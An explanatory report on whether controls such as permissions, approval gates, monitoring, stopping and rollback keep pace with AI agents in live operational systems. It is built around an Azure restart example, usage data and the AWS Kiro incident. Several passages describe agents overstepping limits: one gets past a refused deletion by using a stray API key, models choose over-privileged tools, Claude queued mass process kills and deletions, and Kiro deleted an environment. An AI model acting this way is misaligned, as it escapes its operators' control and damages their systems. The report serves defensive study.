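# Are monitoring, permission and recovery tools ready for AI in operational systems?

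## What the claim says and what the tools do

An AI agent is an AI system equipped with tools that let it act, for example by running commands or calling other services. Usually, a large language model chooses each step based on a goal and the current situation. Organisations now connect agents to *operational systems*, meaning live systems whose failure interrupts a service, loses data or affects equipment. Critics claim that organisations are giving agents authority to act on these systems faster than the tools for limiting, watching, stopping and reversing their actions are maturing. TechTarget's *The AI agent governance gap* makes a simple version of this claim, that agents are spreading faster than chief information officers can manage them. It comes with an interview with David Baum, whose company sells software for governing agents, so he has a commercial interest in people believing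 the claim. The claim may still be true, but testing it requires specifying which tools are meant and what "faster" compares.

### One repair, stage by stage

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent looks after services on the company's Azure cloud. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping live services running. Microsoft's *Execute mitigations* describes a typical job. At 3:47 AM, an alert reports high memory use on a live service called prod-api. The agent queries the monitoring data and finds that memory use is at 94% and has been climbing since 1:30 AM. It finds no recent software changes, retrieves a note that a restart fixed a similar problem in January, and recommends a restart. An engineer clicks Approve. The agent restarts the service, checks that memory use is down to 42%, and closes the incident. The example is Microsoft's illustration, not a record of a real incident,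 but it includes most of the relevant mechanisms.

The agent first needs a credential, which is a key or token that other systems accept as proof that it may act. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* describes an account used only by the agent, which the customer can set up to read only or also to make changes. A *permission* is what a credential technically allows an agent to do, whatever its instructions say. If the customer tells the agent to look after prod-api but gives it the Contributor role on a whole group of resources, it can alter everything in the group. *Least privilege* means granting only the permissions a task needs, for only as long as it needs them. Here, that would be permission, lasting a few minutes, to restart one service. Wider permissions increase the *blast radius*, which is everything a single mistaken action or stolen credential could damage.

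A *tool call* is a request by the agent to take one action through a tool. Reading the memory graph takes one call, and restarting the service takes another. Microsoft's agent runs read commands immediately, but in the default Review mode it holds write commands until someone clicks the button. That button is an *approval gate*, a check by a person or a program that must pass before an action runs. Microsoft's *Run modes* explains that approval and permission are separate conditions and that both must hold. If the agent lacks a permission it needs, it must ask an administrator to lend it theirs, even in Autonomous mode, where it otherwise acts without asking.

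A program can also do the approving. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, built such a gate for a small test application. For each proposed repair their program simulates one minute of operation and looks at every service within three dependency links of the target. It adds up the share of that minute each service spends degraded, weighted by its traffic. The sum, B, is their measure of blast radius (it covers bad repairs and leaves out stolen credentials). The program then computes

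confidence = 1 − (B / Bmax) × (1 − r)

where Bmax is the largest blast radius among the repairs under consideration and r, between 0 and 1, rates how easily engineers can undo that type of action. At the default setting, repairs that score 0.6 or more run automatically and the rest go to a person. A restart has an r of 0.1, so it runs unattended only if its blast radius is at most about 44% of the largest on the list. The comparison is relative, which is a weakness: a damaging restart can pass because a still worse repair happens to be on the list beside it.

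Any gate, human or automatic, makes two kinds of error. Its *false-negative rate* is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless actions it blocks or flags.

Once the action passes, it runs. Microsoft warns that a restart may cause 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. The agent still refuses delete and remove commands and will not modify a resource under a read-only lock. But the permitted write commands include resizing machines and creating role assignments, which grant permissions. A repair can also do harm without deleting anything. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) gives the examples of a restart that corrupts work in progress and a rollback that removes capacity just as demand rises.

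At the next stage, Microsoft's system logs each action with the identity behind it, the time, the condition that prompted it and the result. A *trace* is the ordered record of an agent's inputs, tool calls and results in one task. For prod-api it would include the note from January, so that an engineer could later see whether a bad note had led to a bad restart. *Monitoring* means recording what an agent does and raising an alarm when it departs from what is allowed or expected. The alarm is needed because an engineer who first reads the log in the morning cannot prevent a mistake at 3:47. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, advises organisations to have logs, alerts and a way to interrupt or halt an agent.

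Halting an agent may mean ending its program or revoking its credentials. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) defines revocation as invalidating credentials immediately so that the current session ends. Halting gets harder when the agent has delegated part of its work to other agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a design that maps who delegated what to whom. In VERA, withdrawing one grant leaves a shared agent running as long as another valid grant supports it.

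A stop prevents the next tool call but does not undo previous ones. *Rollback* reverses particular changes so that the system returns to its earlier state, and *restore* rebuilds lost data or services from a backup. Rollback works well for a changed setting but does little for a restart, because whatever the service held only in memory is gone.

Organisations set two targets for recovery. The *recovery time objective* (RTO) is the longest interruption they will accept, and the *recovery point objective* (RPO) is the most recent data they will accept losing, measured in time. Suppose the owner of prod-api sets the RTO at fifteen minutes and the RPO at one hour. A restart that takes a minute meets both. If the agent had instead overwritten a database table at 3:47, and the last backup ran at midnight, staff might rebuild the table in ten minutes and meet the RTO, but they would miss the RPO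 because they would have lost three hours and forty-seven minutes of records.

### Why agents strain tools designed for people and fixed programs

Access controls, logs and backups predate AI agents. Their designers expected users to be either people, who are slow and accountable for their actions, or fixed programs, which do the same thing every time.

Microsoft advertises as an advantage that its agent, unlike a fixed script, may respond to the same symptom with a restart on one occasion and extra capacity on another. This variability makes permissions harder to write. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) identifies two differences between agents and service accounts, the standing accounts that programs use. An agent chooses its actions based on inputs its developer never saw, and it can delegate to other agents. Some of those inputs may be hostile, because an outsider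 can plant instructions for the model in an email or web page (a prompt injection).

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where developers store code in repositories. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs two read-only tools. A common type of access token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can reach. A narrower token would fit this task but fail on a later one, such as fixing a broken build, that requires writing code. In February 2026, staff of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) were still asking the public how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions are hard to predict (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*).

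Two test runs in *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark for agents that repair failing services, illustrate how much the steps can vary. Both involved the same fault, a bad reference to a software image, and the same fix, a rollback. One agent rolled back three minutes after the fault began. The other, working on a different application, identified the right service but made two useless configuration changes and proposed a patch that a policy check rejected. It reached the rollback too late to count. Two runs on different applications are not enough to rank the agents, but whoever wrote the second agent's permissions would have had trouble listing those extra steps in advance.

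Speed also multiplies false alarms. Baum describes an agent exercising a user's permissions 200 times an hour. If nearly all of those actions are harmless, a check with a 1% false-positive rate would raise about two needless flags an hour, or 48 a day, per agent. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post that draws on the replies to Booth and colleagues, warns that people learn to click "allow" by reflex when agents ask for permission too often.

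Agents also frequently act under a person's credentials, because lending them is the quickest way to get started. The agent's actions are then logged as the person's. A better approach is to use a token with separate identifiers for the user who granted the authority and the agent that used it. But even a correctly labelled agent can carry out a request from someone who shouldn't be able to make it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and has broad write access. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both because its own permissions allow it.

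The agencies conclude that governance designed for human actors does not always transfer to agents, and that security tooling for agents has gaps. NIST has a different emphasis, saying that many of these problems, such as shared passwords and overly broad access, are decades old and that the basic standards for dealing with them already exist. Both views can be right, depending on what "outpacing" means.

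### Three readings of "outpacing"

The word may refer to a gap in level, meaning that agents now hold authority that the controls around them cannot contain. Establishing this would require an inventory of the agents that can change live systems, listing each agent's permissions and the controls that actually operate on it. A count of agents or a list of products on the market would not be enough. The standard must also vary with the authority, because an agent that can restart one service needs much less control than one that can edit a payments database.

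A gap in growth means that authority is increasing faster than controls are improving, whatever the current level of either. Testing this claim requires repeated measurements of the same population with the same definitions, and even good data may not give a single answer. Suppose a company has 10 agents that can change live systems, 5 of them under adequate controls. A year later it has 100 such agents, 80 of them under adequate controls. The share without adequate controls has fallen from 50% to 20%, but the number has risen from 5 to 20. Someone judging the company's practices would look at the share and say that controls are catching up, while someone who has to fix the agents' mistakes would look at the number and say the opposite. I see no reason in the arithmetic to prefer either measure.

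The claim can also mean a gap in evidence, where the controls exist but nobody has tested whether they work. The relevant data are test results, such as how many planted harmful actions the gate let through, how many tool calls the agent completed after someone pressed stop, and whether the last practice restore met the RTO and the RPO. Any calculation of the risk that remains with the controls in place uses such results. They also go out of date, since a stop test on last year's model and permissions may be weak evidence about today's. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) observes that existing mechanisms mostly derive an agent's authority from policy, the task or the user's intent, rather than from whether the evidence for its safety still applies. The paper proposes recording the assumptions behind each safety claim, so that a change in an assumption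 also changes what the agent may do.

*Readiness* here means having evidence from testing that a system's controls are adequate for the authority its agent holds. An organisation can therefore own every tool described above and still not be ready. The absence of failures so far is weak evidence of readiness if the organisation's agents have had little chance to cause any.

### Missing, unused, misconfigured or ignored

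A control may fail to stop something because the tool does not exist, or because an existing tool is missing from that system, badly set up or ignored. A survey that records only whether a company "has" a control will not distinguish these cases, which need different remedies.

Some tools are still missing. Parkinson and colleagues know of no mechanism that shows an agent's planner, the component that selects its steps, how much extra authority each option would require and the drawbacks of keeping authority it does not use. Their own proposal is still a design, with research questions left open. NIST reports that work on credentials tying a consumer's agent to its user is at an early stage. Closing gaps like these will take research and agreed standards rather than more software purchases.

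Far more often, the tool exists but nobody has installed it. According to NIST, organisations can already issue short-lived, tightly scoped tokens, yet long-lived keys persist because they are often the fastest way to get an agent running. Fixing this takes budget, management attention and safer defaults. Microsoft's approval gate is on by default for incident response, but a customer can raise the agent's global limit and switch individual triggers to Autonomous, which may be sensible for a test system but a poor choice for prod-api.

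Misconfiguration is harder to spot because the control still appears in the inventory. The joint guidance describes outdated allow lists and systems that check permissions only at start-up, so an old "allow" remains in force after circumstances change. An approval gate may also cover fewer actions than its owner thinks. Microsoft's *Run Modes* distinguishes Azure infrastructure operations, which have system-enforced approval gates, from other actions. Someone has to try a forbidden action by each available route and see whether it goes through, because buying another tool would not help in these cases.

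When people ignore a control, adding another can make matters worse. If engineers approve requests without reading them, a second approval step adds to the requests they don't read. They need fewer requests, limited to actions that are hard to reverse, and enough information and time to refuse one.

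## How much authority agents have in live systems

The public data fall well short of the inventory needed to test for a gap in level. AI companies publish figures on how customers use their agents, researchers survey the teams that build them, and statistical offices count the businesses that use AI at all. Most of these sources measure how long an agent works, how often a person steps in and what kind of task it has, which are only rough guides to what its credentials would let it do.

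### What Anthropic's usage data show

One of the most detailed accounts is *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's public API, which customers use to connect their own software to Claude, and sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The API sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic could not link separate requests into whole tasks. It can follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish.

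A turn in Claude Code runs from the moment Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, but the longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes about three months later, in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat while the user base doubled.

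Approval settings are a better measure of an agent's authority than turn length, since an agent can overwrite a table in a second and a faster model makes the same changes in a shorter turn. Claude Code asks the user to approve each action by default, but users can switch on full auto-approval. New users, those with fewer than 50 sessions, did so in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

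Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, with beginners checking each action beforehand and experienced users letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the most common reasons for interrupting had little to do with danger. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% (which may include some near misses) and stepped in because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Even experienced users interrupted only about 9% of turns. Interrupting an agent, like any other way of stopping it, also doesn't undo what it has already done.

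The API figures are more reassuring. About 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of calls, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. That 0.8% is about 8,000 calls in the sample, which covers only part of Anthropic's traffic. At the rate of 200 actions an hour that David Baum described to TechTarget, an agent with this average mix would take an irreversible action about every 38 minutes. Many of those actions would be minor, like Anthropic's example of sending an email to a customer.

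An action can be reversible and still interrupt a live service. Calls that deploy fixes and patches to production web applications are one of the riskier groups in the sample, with average scores of 3.6 for risk and 4.8 for autonomy on scales from 1 to 10.

The averages also don't show whether the irreversible calls had safeguards or human involvement. About 200,000 calls in the sample had no visible safeguard, and about 270,000 had no visible human involvement. If hardly any of the 8,000 irreversible calls are in those groups, customers are putting controls on the calls that most need them, but if most of them are, the 80% and 73% averages offer little reassurance. One breakdown is somewhat concerning because a person was involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. However, complex tasks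 aren't necessarily risky, since writing a compiler in a test environment doesn't endanger a live service.

Claude assigned all these labels. Anthropic's staff checked by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement but sometimes reported a person where there was none, so the company treats the human-involvement figures as upper bounds. However, the figures could also be too low, because a customer may review the agent's work at a later stage that Claude could not see. Claude also could not distinguish live systems from evaluations, and Anthropic believes that several of the riskiest groups were security tests. The data come from one provider, end in early 2026, and count calls rather than agents, so agents that make many small edits dominate. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls.

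### Buying reliability with restrictions

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners who build agents and interviewed 20 deployment teams between April and November 2025. Of the practitioners surveyed, 86 had a system in production or in a pilot. Sixty of the practitioners with deployed systems reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes. For 68% it was at most ten, and for 47% fewer than five.

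The numbers are so low because the teams restricted what their agents could do. The interviews show that they did this because reliability was their hardest problem and most had no quick automatic way to check whether an agent's work was right. In 16 of the 20 cases, the developers laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. For example, an agent that prepares requests for medical insurance approval always looks up the coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, and has discretion only within each stage.

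Several teams restrict what agents can do in live systems. One team's site reliability agent can read production data and write bug reports but cannot change anything, and it reaches the systems through an intermediate layer that hides their details. At another organisation, engineers carry out the agent's recommendations themselves. Other teams let the agent write only in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and run rule-based checks before its changes reach production. The one agent allowed to explore freely also worked in a sandbox, with rigorous automated tests in place. The Azure agent that restarts prod-api at the click of a button has considerable authority by comparison.

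This is evidence against a simple version of the claim. These teams could have given a capable model more freedom, but they limited its authority because they could not verify its work well enough.

It is uncertain how far the finding generalises, because Pan and colleagues recruited through agent-building events, an online course and their own professional networks. They warn against treating the results as fixed estimates of prevalence, and teams with a failed deployment may have been less inclined to take part. A ten-step limit also restricts only how long an agent works, and an agent can delete a database in one step if its credentials allow it. The teams put correctness ahead of security and relied on measures such as read-only access for both. That works as long as the access stays read-only, but even a read-only agent could expose confidential data, which 69% of the surveyed systems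 retrieved.

### Usage data since the spring of 2026

Later figures suggest that coding agents, at least, have moved closer to live systems. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) classified about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 by main purpose. Operating software, which covers deploying, configuring, running pipelines and monitoring, grew from 14% to 21% of sessions. The category includes test servers as well as live ones, so the 21% is not a count of agents in production.

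Each prompt in those sessions set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. A typical Claude Code turn was therefore about as long as the limit that two thirds of the systems studied by Pan and colleagues stayed within, although a "step" and an "action" may not be the same unit. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it, including which commands to run. In a live system, decisions about how to do a task can matter more. For example, an engineer may ask for more disk space and leave the agent to choose between deleting old logs and deleting old backups. The study also leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity and where no one is present to object.

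Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and that 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. As of June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Most of these rules are broad. Many cover a language interpreter such as Python, which is nearly the same as approving everything, because a script can do almost anything the user's account can do.

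These percentages are not directly comparable with those from February, since some count users and others count sessions. Anthropic published them to argue for replacing the prompts, 97% of which users approve, with an automatic reviewer, so it had an interest in showing that people use the prompts badly. It announced that the reviewer would become the default for new sessions on several of its plans from 14 August. Users who had been approving each action thus give the agent more freedom but gain a different control, and whether this makes them safer depends on how good the reviewer is. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

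The same announcement describes a single long-running session at Anthropic in which Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, which are groups of containers that run software together. Claude also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. The reviewer flagged the commands before they ran.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's figures to show similar growth in the use of Codex, the company's agent for coding and other office work. Weekly active users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026. In a small sample of individual account holders, the share who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. A model estimated these durations from the text of the requests. About a third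 of organisational users ran two or more agents at once at some point in the week studied, which divides the attention of anyone supervising them.

Only 17.3% of people using OpenAI's products through an organisation had used Codex in the previous 28 days. Large tasks also do not necessarily need broad permissions. An agent can spend the equivalent of a working day on a market report without access to live systems, while a firewall change needs that access but takes only a minute.

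*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) addresses permissions more directly by looking at the tools themselves. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected 177,436 public tools built for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. A language model sorted them into tools that read data, tools that analyse it and tools that change something. Tools that change something rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. General-purpose tools, such as those that operate a web browser or run arbitrary code, rose from 41% to 50%. These are harder to restrict, because an agent with permission to use a browser can do many different things in it.

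Downloads count installations, and Stein cautions that the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. Most of the tools that make changes support medium-stakes work such as editing files. Payments are an exception. The number of public packages with tools that can execute them grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

### How fast organisations are adopting agents

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of McKinsey's annual AI survey, which drew 1,719 responses from 97 nations in May and June 2026. Among respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* gives the results by function. Twelve per cent of all respondents reported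 scaling agents in IT, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. The IT figure is probably more informative here than the 40%, because many of the credentials for live systems are held in IT. But "scaling" could mean running a thousand agents that summarise support tickets or ten that can restart servers, so neither figure measures how much authority agents have.

Official statistics cover a more representative set of businesses, but they measure AI use of any kind. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of US businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, and 20% to 23% expected to use it within six months. A business that uses a chatbot to draft letters counts the same as one whose agents edit its databases. The figures are higher when weighted by employment because large firms use AI more.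 In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, but those firms accounted for 32% of employment.

Until November 2025, the survey question behind these figures covered AI used in producing goods or services. It now covers AI in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026), so a jump between older and newer figures partly reflects the change in wording.

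The number of businesses using AI is growing much more slowly than the use of coding agents. One likely explanation is that agents are gaining authority mainly in organisations that already used AI, which is consistent with McKinsey's split between large and small organisations. If so, a count of adopting firms understates the growth in what agents are allowed to do, and that growth is concentrated in large firms, many of which already have security teams and backups.

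### Why unused capability does not show adequate control

Anthropic argues that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% success rate on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Even the 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code lasted only about 42 minutes. Anthropic says the two numbers are not directly comparable, because METR's measures the difficulty of a task in human working time and the other measures how long the agent ran. An agent that fails half the time may also be useful for writing code that someone will test, but that success rate doesn't show that it can handle a live database.

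Even if the overhang is real, it doesn't settle whether granted autonomy is outpacing the controls, because it compares that autonomy with the model's capability. In the prod-api example, the agent might be capable of managing the whole cloud account, while its owner lets it do nothing except restart services without asking. Its autonomy is then far below its capability. But if its credential covers the entire resource group, nobody has tried the stop button and the last backup failed, the controls are inadequate even for the little autonomy it has. A more capable model would widen the overhang without improving the controls.

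The overhang could still be indirect evidence of readiness if people were limiting agents' autonomy to what their controls could support. Pan and colleagues' interviews suggest that some teams did this in 2025. Anthropic's data give less support for this explanation, because Claude Code users use automatic approval more often as they gain experience. Several hundred sessions without a disaster may be a fair reason to trust the model with similar work, but they do not test whether a backup can be restored.

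## Permissions: identities, credentials and limits

The prod-api agent can restart a service only because someone gave it a credential that allows restarts. Organisations can narrow this authority through the agent's identity, the credential, the check the receiving service makes on the request, and the isolation around the agent.

### From identity to network rules

An organisation first needs to tell the agent apart from the people and programs around it. The standards that Booth and colleagues are considering for this include SPIFFE and SCIM, neither of which sets the agent's permissions. SPIFFE gives each running program a cryptographic identity that other systems can verify. SCIM automates creating, updating and revoking identities across systems, which is useful when an organisation retires an agent.

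The credential records that decision. Under OAuth, a widely used authorisation standard, the credential is an access token, a string that the agent's software sends with every request. A token can have a scope (the kinds of action it allows), an audience (the service it is meant for) and an expiry time.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out how an agent gets such a token for a tool server, a program that offers tools to agents. The agent's software first sends a request without a token. The server rejects it and names the required scope, for example "files:read". The software then sends the user to an authorisation server, which issues a token once the user consents. The software repeats the request with the token attached. The tool server must check that the token is valid and was issued for that server. If the token is valid but its scope is too narrow, the server rejects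 the request and should name the missing scope.

A short expiry limits how long a thief can use a stolen token, but it does little to limit the agent. At the 200 actions an hour that David Baum described, an agent can take 50 actions before a fifteen-minute token expires. Software that also holds a refresh token can get new access tokens without asking the user again, so its authority may last far longer than any single token. NIST notes that anyone who obtains an ordinary token can use it. An extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties the token to a cryptographic key, which makes many stolen copies useless.

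Permission scopes are often coarse. A token with "files:write" passes the scope check for every file, whether the agent is correcting a typo or overwriting the payroll. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that least privilege has to apply at several levels, including which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, which object or amount the agent enters, and how much data comes back. A scope that allows restarts in general would not stop an agent from restarting the wrong service, because that mistake is in what the agent enters.

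Isolation further limits what the agent can reach. A sandbox restricts the files and commands available to it, and network rules restrict the addresses it can contact. If the agent cannot reach a database's address, a stolen password for that database is useless to it. But network rules cannot allow one action and block another when both go through the same address. An agent that restarts services through a cloud provider's management interface can often send deletion requests there too, and only its permissions can block the deletions while allowing the restarts.

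### Borrowed credentials and delegation

Running an agent under its operator's account makes the logs confusing and gives the agent access to everything the operator's job might require in a year. Revoking that access may also lock the operator out, which gives people a reason to hesitate when they need to act quickly.

An agent with its own account can have narrower permissions, and staff can cut it off separately. Enterprise Security Tech reports that US and allied cyber agencies recommend giving every agent a distinct identity and tightly limited privileges.

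However, a separate account does not stop someone with few permissions from getting the agent to act for them, as the insider did with the patching agent. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. The remedy is to allow only what the user, the agent and the task all permit:

allowed actions = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ task's permissions

Suppose an engineer who may restart services and delete storage gives an agent a task concerning prod-api, and the agent has permission to restart twelve services, including prod-api. For this task, the agent is allowed only to restart prod-api. If an analyst who has no right to restart services makes the same request, the agent isn't allowed to do anything. When an alert starts the job, there is no user whose permissions can limit the agent, so the limits on the agent and the task have to be tight enough on their own.

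The same principle applies when one agent delegates to another. If the prod-api agent asks a second agent to find out which software version is running, the second agent only needs permission to read one service. Passing on the first agent's token is easier, but the second agent could then restart the service too, and the log might not show which of them did it. Similarly, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids a tool server that calls another service from forwarding the token it received. The server must get a separate token for that call. This keeps each token tied to one service, but someone still has to choose a narrower scope for the second token.

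### A permission set for one restart

The table gives an illustrative permission set for the agent that looks after prod-api. The service keeps its data on a separate storage volume.

| Action | Resource | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Read status | prod-api | Yes |
| Read metrics and logs | prod-api | Yes |
| Restart | prod-api | Yes, for 15 minutes after an alert |
| Change settings or software version | prod-api | No |
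| Delete, overwrite or detach | prod-api's storage volume | No |
| Delete or shorten retention | prod-api's backups | No |
| Create credentials or grant roles | Anything | No |

The last row protects the others, because an agent that can grant roles can give itself permission to delete the volume. The ban on changing settings also matters, because a new setting could point the service at an empty volume and make its data appear to vanish.

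Not every platform offers permissions this fine. In Kubernetes, a common system for running containers, the usual restart command edits the service's deployment record. A role that allows the restart therefore also allows other edits to that record, such as changing the software version. The owner can solve this by giving the agent a small tool that accepts only a service's name and restarts that service. The tool holds the wider permission, and the agent does not. One team in Pan and colleagues' study put a similar intermediate layer in front of its production systems.

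Suppose a deployment script on the same machine contains an API key for the whole cloud account. The agent tries to free disk space by deleting the volume, and the storage service rejects the request. The agent then searches the files for another way to finish the job, finds the key and sends the request again with it. The key is genuine and allows deletion, so the service deletes the volume. Every entry in the table was correct, but the service checks only the credential it receives, not the table.

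An agent doesn't have to be malicious or unusually capable to gain more access than its official account allows. NIST warns that API keys give broad access and are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs, and that agents may find orphaned credentials and use them to gain privileges. An agent can therefore do anything that any credential within its reach allows. An organisation that has restricted the agent's official account still has to search for other keys the agent could reach.

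*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a more systematic remedy, in which a program reads the text of an agent's task and computes a permission set when it assigns the work. No company could do this for each task of each employee. The paper argues that an agent cannot misuse a credential withheld in this way, however capable it becomes. This is a strong advantage over instructing the model to behave, but only if the agent cannot reach another copy of the credential. The text of the task may also be unreliable. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* objects that in PAuth, a similar system, a manipulated prompt could request wider permissions than the user intended.

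### How much of the authority goes unused

The excess-privilege ratio is a simple measure of how far a permission set exceeds what the agent uses:

excess-privilege ratio = (permissions granted − permissions used) / permissions granted

The prod-api agent in the table has three permissions and uses all of them, so its ratio is 0. If its owner gave it a role with 200 permissions and it used the same three, the ratio would be 197/200, or 98.5%. Parkinson and colleagues describe a GitHub assistant that needs two of its roughly 40 tools to summarise the issues in a repository, so its ratio on that task is about 95%.

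A high ratio is a reason to look closer, but unused permissions may still be necessary. Suppose the prod-api agent also has permission to roll back a faulty release and needs it twice a year. In most months that permission looks excessive, and an administrator who removes it will discover the mistake during an outage. A longer observation period helps, but it is often better to remove the permission and let the agent request it when needed. This lowers the ratio and still allows the rollback.

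The ratio also counts all permissions equally, although permission to delete a backup matters more than permission to read a graph. Worse, the ratio improves when an agent uses permissions it doesn't need. If the agent with 200 permissions needlessly used ten more of them, its ratio would fall from 98.5% to 93.5%. The permissions an agent needs depend on the task, and *SkillScope* (2026) points out that the same action can be legitimate in one task and excessive in another.

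*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a review of attacks on agents, proposes measuring the out-of-role action rate, which is the share of an agent's executed actions that its role does not allow. This rate catches some of this misuse, but it depends on a well-defined role, because an agent whose role allows everything has a rate of zero. Using both measures would make it harder for an overly broad role to score well.

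The available figures on unused permissions are alarming, but they aren't specific to agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions. They also cite a study that found 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs that run on code repositories) had more permissions than they needed. An agent that took over an existing account could inherit similar excess permissions. Organisations were already granting far more permissions than anyone used, which makes it less likely that agents caused the problem.

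The evidence specific to agents comes mainly from tests of how models choose between tools. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) gave 11 models tools with different levels of privilege and measured how often they used one with more privileges than necessary. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in fewer than 10% of cases. Parkinson and colleagues, citing what appears to be the same test, report that 6 of 11 agents did so in more than 30% of cases across 544 scenarios. The models chose more privileged tools substantially more often after a tool had failed.

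That last result matters especially in operational systems, because an agent repairing a broken service will routinely encounter failing tools. If a restart command times out, the agent becomes more likely to try something more powerful, even though retrying the command might have been enough.

*FORTIS* (2026) found similar behaviour under ordinary conditions, with no attacker. Models asked to act on several items chose tools with access to many resources, although they could have used a narrower tool on each item in turn. They also chose more powerful tools to get optional features that narrower ones lacked.

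Choosing a broad tool does no harm by itself, and many of these choices would have completed the task correctly. The tests supplied the broad tools, so they measure what models do with excess authority, not how much organisations grant. Together, the tests and the figures on cloud accounts are reasonable evidence that agents would often use excess permissions that people leave unused. They do not give the excess-privilege ratio of agents in production, which is needed to support the claim.

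### The Cost Explorer interruption

The best-known dispute over an agent's permissions concerns Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. In mid-December 2025, an interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their cloud spending. The Financial Times later reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that it lasted 13 hours. According to GeekWire's summary, those sources said engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervention. Several employees said it was the second disruption in recent months to involve AI tools, and the senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

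Amazon published a rebuttal attributing the event to user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and said the same could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. The disruption affected one service in one of AWS's 39 geographic regions. It did not affect computing, storage or databases, and no customer contacted the company about it. A spokesperson told Reuters, in a report carried by The Standard, that the event was brief and that the region was one of two in mainland China. The rebuttal does not give a duration.

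AWS told The Stack that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action, and that the engineer was using "a role with broader permissions than expected". AWS called this an access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue.

Amazon also said that the claim of a second event affecting AWS was "entirely false". A second incident apparently did occur, but Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about where. The Financial Times had reported that Amazon acknowledged a second incident but said it did not affect a customer-facing AWS service, and an Amazon spokesperson later told GeekWire that it took place elsewhere in the company.

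Afterwards, Amazon introduced what it called numerous safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access. The Stack pointed out that the company did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule applies to agents' access.

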